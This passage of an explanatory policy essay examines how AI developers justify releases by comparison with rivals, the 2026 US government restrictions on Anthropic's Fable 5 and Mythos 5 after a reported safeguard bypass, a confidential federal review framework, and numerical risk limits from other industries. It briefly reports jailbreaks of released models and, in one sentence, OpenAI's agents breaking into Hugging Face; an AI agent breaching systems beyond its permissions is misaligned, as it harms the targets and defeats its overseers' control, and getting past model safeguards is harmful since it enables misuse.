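OpenAI and Anthropic therefore assign the burden of proof in opposite ways. OpenAI can't use its clause if it knows nothing about a rival's safeguards, so its own requirements stay in force, while neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if it knows nothing about its rivals.

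Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) clarified on 2 April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

Anthropic's own procedures also require it to publish an analysis if it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed. The analysis must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

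When the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The trust is a separate body that helps oversee the company. The extra approvals make the argument harder to use casually, but Anthropic has set no limit on how much total risk the board and the trust may accept.

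### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind (2025) also described protecting advanced models from theft as a collective-action problem, meaning that each company's efforts achieve much less unless the others make them too. Thieves who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one from another.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* applies this reasoning to some of the company's other safety measures. Google DeepMind writes that these would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this passage doesn't set conditions for lowering safeguards. It could still support an argument for lowering them, since a company may see little reason to pay for a measure it believes will achieve little.

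Meta's 2025 framework could have a similar effect because it uses existing tools as its baseline. If Meta counts its rivals' public models as existing tools, a rival's release could bring Meta's model below the threshold without Meta changing anything. It is unclear whether Meta also has a clause about competitors.

### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses development to build better safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused may also lose its ability to do useful safety research.

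Safeguards can require substantial computing, which makes the concern about competition more plausible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing for training or serving customers.

OpenAI has made a similar argument for shared rules. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

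Critics of Anthropic's change reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing requires a sacrifice. They also say the old policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written that it depended on rivals if that was what it meant. Defenders of the change answer that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

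The warning is a fair point in Anthropic's favour. But if a company can withdraw its promise when keeping it would be a competitive disadvantage, outsiders can't rely on it much. Anthropic also wrote in the July version that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful companies pressed ahead, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the old pledge because it expected this problem, although the pledge had not yet put it behind.

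Whether it helps for one company to pause alone depends partly on the kind of danger. A company that stays in the market does little to prevent cyberattacks if attackers can use a careless rival's model, and its own release may help a few more of them. The case for staying is stronger when the danger comes from whoever builds the most advanced systems, because a careful leading company may find safety methods that others can use or have more influence over regulation.

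A pause could also lead rivals to slow down because they feel less pressure, or to speed up because they see a chance to take the lead. There is little evidence about which is more likely. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September despite the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so a leading company can evidently pause briefly and remain a serious competitor, though a pause of a year or more would make this much harder.

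If every company waits for proof that the others are careful before taking precautions itself, none may ever go first. Each company also has a commercial reason to judge its rivals harshly, because a rival that seems careless gives it an excuse to release its own model.

### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted when it tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The developer of a closed model could therefore argue that its own safeguards achieve little once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

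But the leading open-weight models were less capable at hacking than the best closed ones when AISI compared them in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also from a Chinese company, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

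Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so AISI's estimate puts it level with closed models from about November 2025 to February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came out later, in April, so GLM-5.2 doesn't support the claim that attackers could already get everything those two models offered.

Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. But a model can match a rival at general work and still be months behind it at hacking, so a developer citing an open-weight model as its baseline should compare that model with its own on the ability that makes its own dangerous.

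It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 matches closed models that needed safeguards against hacking. OpenAI had already used its blocking system on three models before GPT-5.5, but a range of four to seven months is too wide to show whether GLM-5.2 is as capable as any of them. Anthropic's main policy has no hacking threshold, so it can't settle the question either.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both been adding biology safeguards since mid-2025, so the leading closed models from the winter of 2025–26 probably had them. But AISI's comparison covers only hacking, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is as good as those models at biology.

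It is also unclear whether Z.ai or DeepSeek has published any thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies. If a developer has no such policy, rivals and the public have no stated standard for judging its releases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier on capability but remain far behind on safety.

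Withholding a closed model can make a difference only until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one could have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November 2026. Matching it might take longer, because Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Defenders can use this time to repair flaws, but AISI warned that the shrinking gap between closed and open-weight models leaves them less time to prepare, The Decoder reports.

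Even after an open-weight model catches up, a closed developer's safeguards have some value. An unskilled criminal may not know how to set up a large model and remove its safeguards, or may not have the computers to run it. If a popular chatbot answered the same requests without blocks, it could help people who would never have used the open-weight version. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would do little to preserve those safeguards, because almost any working safeguard is more protective than one users can remove.

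The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on the marginal-risk argument just because closed models are equally capable. In the earlier example, five closed models together helped 410 of the 1,000 people who wanted to carry out an attack. If a sixth developer published an equally capable open-weight model and everyone could run it without safeguards, the other 590 would get help too. That release would add more risk than the five closed models combined, and the developer couldn't undo it by withdrawing the model.

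## Did government review make the decisions consistent?

If developers judge risk differently, and each release makes the next one easier to justify, one remedy is to have a single body judge every model. The United States moved toward this in June 2026. Within a month, Anthropic had suspended two models because of a government directive, and officials had asked OpenAI to limit a third but taken no reported action over a fourth. By early December, the government had not published a standard that would explain the differences.

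### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after calling off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a set of tests and a framework for working with developers.

The tests are classified and measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

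The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports and law firms often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then its partners another 30, the public would get the model 60 days after the government did.

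The order covers only part of what a developer has to decide. Its threshold concerns hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered. Crossing the threshold marks a model for review, but the order doesn't specify what finding should delay a release or how much risk is acceptable. It also rules out reading its provisions as a mandatory licensing requirement. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and wrote that such "government overreach" would discourage free speech and innovation.

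### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different and compulsory power against Anthropic. These dates come from the order and from Anthropic's own announcements:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners |
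| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for all customers.

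The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The department used its authority over exports. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the government's AI reviews, alleges that officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The executive order's promise not to require licences applies only to what the order itself authorises, so it did not prevent the department from acting under export law.

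The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing that people couldn't get from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers use the same kind of marginal-risk argument to justify releases.

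A single bypass of Fable 5's filters is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Someone could therefore get past a filter and receive only harmless help. Anthropic said this was what happened in the reported bypass, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has published no account of its own. Even if the company was right about this bypass, officials could reasonably have worried that someone would soon find a worse one. Anthropic itself thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But it argued that if the government applied the standard of withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass to every leading developer, they would essentially have to stop releasing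 new models.

The company supported, in principle, giving officials the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with AISI and several private organisations.

### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during routine programming.

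CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of the original safeguards, although another part had issued the directive because of a gap in them. The two views are compatible, since strong safeguards can still leave more risk than an official is willing to accept, but the department has not explained how it weighed them.

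Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to lend technical staff to help with the tests. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic did not say which of these promises, if any, the government had required in return for lifting the controls.

Some of Mythos 5's users waited longer to regain access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it for the wider group of American and foreign partners. Protect Democracy says the government has not disclosed which organisations it approved first or how it chose them.

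### How the government treated OpenAI

In late June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

The scores don't prove that the two models were equally dangerous. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, and CyberGym doesn't show whether a model can combine several flaws into a full attack. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Still, an official who restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability would need evidence beyond CyberGym to explain why GPT-5.5-Cyber needed no restriction.

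No directive against GPT-5.5-Cyber was reported. OpenAI said it had expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the European Union. At the time, Anthropic could not let any foreign national use its two models. Axios asked the White House and OpenAI about the release, but neither replied.

However, the government did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the broadcaster DW (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Protect Democracy alleges that the government and OpenAI reached a private agreement on this in late June. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July.

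| Model | Intended users | Reported government action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Barred foreign nationals three days after launch |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of partners | Barred foreign nationals three days after launch |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (update) | Security companies and researchers | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Vetted partners first, then the public | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release |

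A limit agreed before launch does far less damage than an order to withdraw a product that customers already use. Both companies had to restrict a model in June, but only Anthropic had to interrupt its customers' work without warning.

### Which explanation fits?

The reported bypass probably prompted the directive, since Anthropic's account supports this and the government lifted the controls after the company fixed the problem. But the bypass concerned Fable 5, and the directive also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards because its users were vetted. Officials may have restricted Mythos 5 because it used the same underlying model, but a gap in Fable 5's filters didn't make Mythos 5 more dangerous.

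The government also doesn't seem to have responded to every bypass in this way. AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 was more serious than a narrow bypass, but no US directive was reported. OpenAI had changed its safeguards before launching the model, but we don't know whether this difference in timing mattered to officials.

Access terms explain more of the contrast with OpenAI. Fable 5 was available to anyone, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work and agreed to release GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted partners first. A government worried about unknown users would have good reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly. That reason doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which was limited to a restricted group of users from the start.

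Political conflict could have made officials quicker to use a compulsory power. Anthropic and the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, had already fought in court over the company's refusal to let the government use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that in March a federal judge paused the government's measures against the company and wrote that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic". *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces the full order. Emil Michael, a senior department official, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

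Hostility may have influenced the government's decisions, but it doesn't explain them on its own. Axios mentioned reports that personality clashes had contributed to the June directive. However, the March ruling was preliminary and concerned different measures. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict a model in June, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks.

Because officials had no stated standard, they could treat similar models differently without having to justify the difference, and outsiders can't tell whether they had good reasons. The missing standard doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly. The bypass probably prompted the directive, and access terms probably account for some of the difference between the companies. It is unclear how much politics mattered.

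After the episode, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily other people could obtain the technique.

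Such a scale would help officials compare jailbreaks, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model. The first criterion also uses existing tools as its baseline, so a jailbreak would score lower as rival models improved. By Anthropic's own account, the bypass that led to its suspension would have scored low on that criterion. This is a reason for people outside the companies to help set the rules, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong.

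### A framework that only some companies have seen

The government finished its voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Next Web reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

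Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. According to Stan (2026), in The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and groups from both left and right were calling for the framework to be published.

The framework may also leave out the models that are hardest to control. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only US developers' most advanced products. If both descriptions are right, a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 would get no review, even though its developer can't withdraw it after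 release.

The framework was still confidential on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and that the process had been "productive". The public doesn't know whether the government's reviewers agreed with OpenAI that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, or even whether they gave an opinion.

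Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text, the names of the participants and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests or threshold. There was no sign of a ruling or publication by early December.

By then, the administration had shifted its attention to a voluntary accord signed with six technology companies on 29 September. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts the June plan for government review with this lighter approach, which relies on companies' own controls and outside auditors. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

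A public standard could still emerge. In October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its report is supposed to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Emil Michael, who had attacked the court ruling in Anthropic's favour, is one of the task force's vice chairs. Clayton has also said the group is considering requiring companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

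### How much needs to be secret?

The White House has said little publicly to justify keeping the framework confidential. The official who confirmed that it was complete acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is stronger, because published tasks could show attackers which methods work, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. A Semafor columnist says the reviews are useful mainly for giving the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it may want for its own attacks and defences. He also doubts that there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

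Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government must withhold details that would help an attacker, but argues that it could still publish its criteria and its definition of a covered model. Without these, people may suspect that the government approved a company because of its political connections, or stopped one because it had fallen out of favour. The article gives the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example that raises the second suspicion.

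The critics have the stronger argument about the threshold, which could be published without revealing the tests. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" but not all its tests, and AISI reports scores for named models without revealing every task. Secrecy offers limited protection against a developer trying to keep a model just below the threshold, because the June order allows the NSA to share its assessments with developers. The largest companies may therefore learn roughly where the threshold lies, while smaller competitors and the public do not.

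Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to fill gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, independent evaluators published a detailed study of the agents' behaviour. Protect Democracy points out that these evaluators can't know whether the government now tests for that behaviour, so they may repeat its work or overlook something the government has also missed.

### One reviewer without a public threshold

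A single reviewer with the power to block releases could prevent the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone. The June framework doesn't give the government that power, because developers can decline to take part and the order sets no consequence for a bad result. The government can sometimes use export controls to force a company to act, but it has not said how dangerous a model must be before it will do so. Developers therefore still make their own release decisions, without knowing whether officials will intervene later.

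Even if the reviewer had full authority, outsiders who saw only its decisions could not tell whether they were consistent. Suppose it secretly accepts up to a 2% chance of catastrophe from any company's model. It blocks one company's model because it estimates the chance at 3%, and allows another's because it estimates 1%. A reviewer that favoured the second company could make the same two decisions.

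Outsiders could check whether the decisions were consistent if the reviewer published its threshold and its finding on each model. For Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, they could see whether the government had placed the two models on opposite sides of the same threshold or had used a different threshold for each company.

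## Could AI have one limit on acceptable risk, as other industries do?

Regulators in other industries have published numerical limits on risk for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

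A similar limit for AI would stop each developer from choosing its own level of acceptable risk. But developers would still have to estimate their models' risk to compare it with the limit, and those estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Where the British figures came from

Britain's best-known risk limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work and used to license nuclear power stations. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public didn't yet have enough information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

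| Yearly risk of death for one person | What the figure marks | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that large groups of workers should face | About the highest risk such groups ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in a road accident |
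| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear stations | The inquiry into another station, Hinkley Point C, proposed it, and HSE thought it achievable |
| 1 in 1 million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. Between the upper limits and one in a million, a company must therefore make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding precautions until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

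HSE set these limits at levels similar to the risks people already accepted, rather than deriving them from a theory of how much a life is worth. It also had to choose figures that companies couldn't easily manipulate. The Hinkley Point inquiry had suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers, but HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard because a company could lower the average by counting more office staff as workers.

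HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a later document covering all industries, adds a limit for large accidents. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a group of industrial sites on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, the sites were improved, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

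HSE says its limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. Even HSE, the regulator best known for numerical limits, calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense.

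### American goals, and why there is no universal number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined tolerable risk by comparison with other dangers. According to Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the idea came from the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, and the NRC issued its goals in 1986 after discussing them in many forums. NRC policy states two numerical objectives for people who live near a nuclear plant:

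- An average person's risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If 50 in every 100,000 people died in other accidents each year, the first objective would limit the annual risk of dying in a reactor accident to one in two million. That limit would become stricter if roads and homes became safer, even if the reactor hadn't changed.

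In 1990, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to NRC (1998). But the goals are a policy, not a regulation, and they mainly influence the NRC's own rules, including its guidelines for deciding whether existing plants need upgrades.

Other industries don't share one limit. Many regulators limit the risk to an individual to one in a million a year, probably because they copied the figure from each other. Limits on large accidents vary much more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. The first figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the second from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

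People also still disagree about who should set the limit. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, because it considered the existing culture overly conservative. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is acting on all the recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027.

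If an AI regulator copied an existing limit, its choice of limit could determine whether a model was acceptable. Suppose a model created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed eight million people. With a world population of eight billion, each person's yearly risk would be one in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But HSE's limit for large accidents is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, so the same model would be intolerable by a wide margin. A limit on individual risk suits a factory that endangers its neighbours, but a limit on large accidents makes more sense for AI because a single misuse could affect people everywhere.

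### How often do drug regulators agree?

Drug regulators show how far independent reviewers can agree without a numerical limit on risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both require evidence that a new drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. They review much of the same evidence, and their staff meet in joint working groups, but each agency decides separately.

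*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) compared the European and US drug regulators' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The researchers worked for the two agencies. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91% of cases, rising to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for another review. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the reverse happened once. In the end, the agencies disagreed on only two drugs, ataluren and corifollitropin alfa, which were available in Europe but not in the United States.

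The agreement rate is high partly because both agencies approve most of the drugs they review, as companies usually apply only when they expect to succeed. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. The sample also included only applications on which both agencies had reached a decision.

The agencies agreed less often when the outcome was harder to predict. Each has a programme that gives extra support to promising drugs at an early stage. From 2016 to 2020, companies asked both agencies to admit the same drug in 151 cases, and RAPS reports that the agencies gave the same answer in 93 (62%). Random decisions with the same approval rates would have matched in about half the cases at most. The programmes have somewhat different entry rules, which explains some of the disagreement, but the agencies also interpreted the same data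 differently.

When the EMA and FDA disagreed on a full application, the most common reason was that they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked. The second most common was that they had seen different clinical data. Companies often applied in the United States first, so the EMA sometimes had an extra trial or longer follow-up by the time it reviewed a drug. In those cases, it was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or allow a broader use. Sharing all the data would remove only the second cause, since Pink Sheet's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* (2019) reports that the agencies had drawn different conclusions about efficacy from the same data.

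Regulators can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 28 cancer approvals that the EMA granted after the FDA had approved the same use. In 19 of them, the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA in at least one part of its analysis. Similarly, two AI developers could both release their models while disagreeing about the danger, and they might then disagree about whether to release a later model.

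### One drug and two verdicts

The two agencies reached different decisions in 2021 on aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When Biogen analysed a fuller set of data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

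The FDA's clinical reviewers were willing to rely on the successful trial, but its statistical reviewer was not. In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a measurable change that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Both trials had shown that the drug reduced amyloid, and the FDA judged that this was enough, provided that Biogen ran another trial to confirm the benefit.

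In December 2021, the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing the drug. It concluded that the two trials conflicted, that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and helping patients, and that brain scans of some patients had shown swelling or bleeding. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022 and later gave up the drug altogether.

Both agencies accepted that the drug reduced amyloid, but they disagreed about whether that was good enough evidence of a benefit, and the FDA had a legal route that allowed it to accept that evidence. A shared numerical limit on side effects would not have settled this, because the agencies would still have disagreed about what patients gained.

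Capability test scores, like amyloid levels, are easy to measure, but people care about the harm that might follow. Drug companies can run another trial to check whether patients improve, but nobody can run a trial that gives a new AI model to some criminals and not others to measure the harm it causes.

### Proposals for AI limits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, propose a way to use numerical limits despite this problem. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might allow its model to raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack above a certain size by no more than a stated number of percentage points. The company would then work out the level of ability at which the model would exceed that limit, and use that level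 to help set its capability thresholds.

To work backwards from a risk limit, the company needs a risk model, which describes each step from an ability to a harm. A risk model for biological weapons might cover how an attacker gets an idea, acquires a pathogen, grows it, prepares it and releases it. The company estimates how much the AI model would help at each step, then looks for the ability that would push the total risk over the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

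The researchers would also let a company compare its risk estimate directly with the limit before a release. But they don't think current estimates are reliable enough for either use to settle a decision alone. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on capability thresholds.

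They give several reasons for writing the limit down anyway. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes this harder. Measuring different dangers in the same unit also helps a company spend its safety budget sensibly. Without a common unit, it might unknowingly accept a hundred times more expected harm from hacking than from biology.

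However, the same incentive could lead a company to lower its risk estimate until it fits under the limit. Asking different experts about different steps would partly address this, because nobody could easily adjust the total. The researchers also recommend that regulators check the estimates, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, make broader recommendations in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They advise developers to estimate both the likelihood and the severity of each harm, compare the risk with a suitable baseline, and leave a margin of safety for errors in their estimates. They want a range of affected groups to help set the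 thresholds, and they prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to waiting for better data.

A wider scope would catch harms that most developers' frameworks ignore, but it makes a single limit harder to apply. A regulator can add up the costs of two cyberattacks, but it is much less clear how to add the cost of a cyberattack to the harm from widespread discrimination, or whether the total would mean anything. A separate limit for each kind of harm seems more practical.

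Some researchers have begun to build the risk models that such limits need. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes several from 2025. One group estimates how much an AI model reduces the cost of the hardest steps in a cyberattack. Another adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries, working forwards from an AI ability to the harm it could cause and backwards from a disaster to its possible causes.

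A third method, by Murray and colleagues, produces numerical estimates. They choose a representative attack, such as a criminal group using AI to send ransomware to small businesses, and divide it into steps. They estimate how often each step would succeed without AI, use test results to estimate how much AI would help, and combine these estimates into a total. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. There is still little evidence about how accurate such models are, because they rely heavily on expert judgment where past data are missing.

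### From a test result to expected harm

A simplified version of such a calculation, using invented figures, shows the difficulty. Two developers have equally capable models, each of which completes a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. Under a regulator's common limit, a release may add no more than $30 million a year in expected damage from cyberattacks.

Both developers use the same formula:

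added harm = attackers × attempts × safeguard failure rate × added chance of success × damage per attack

They agree on four of the five inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups able and willing to use the model for an attack | 200 |
| Attempts by each group per year | 5 |
| Share of attempts in which the safeguards fail | 5% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $10 million |

The 200 groups make 1,000 attempts a year. Safeguards fail in 5% of them, so the model helps with 50. The developers must then estimate how much its help raises the chance that an attack succeeds.

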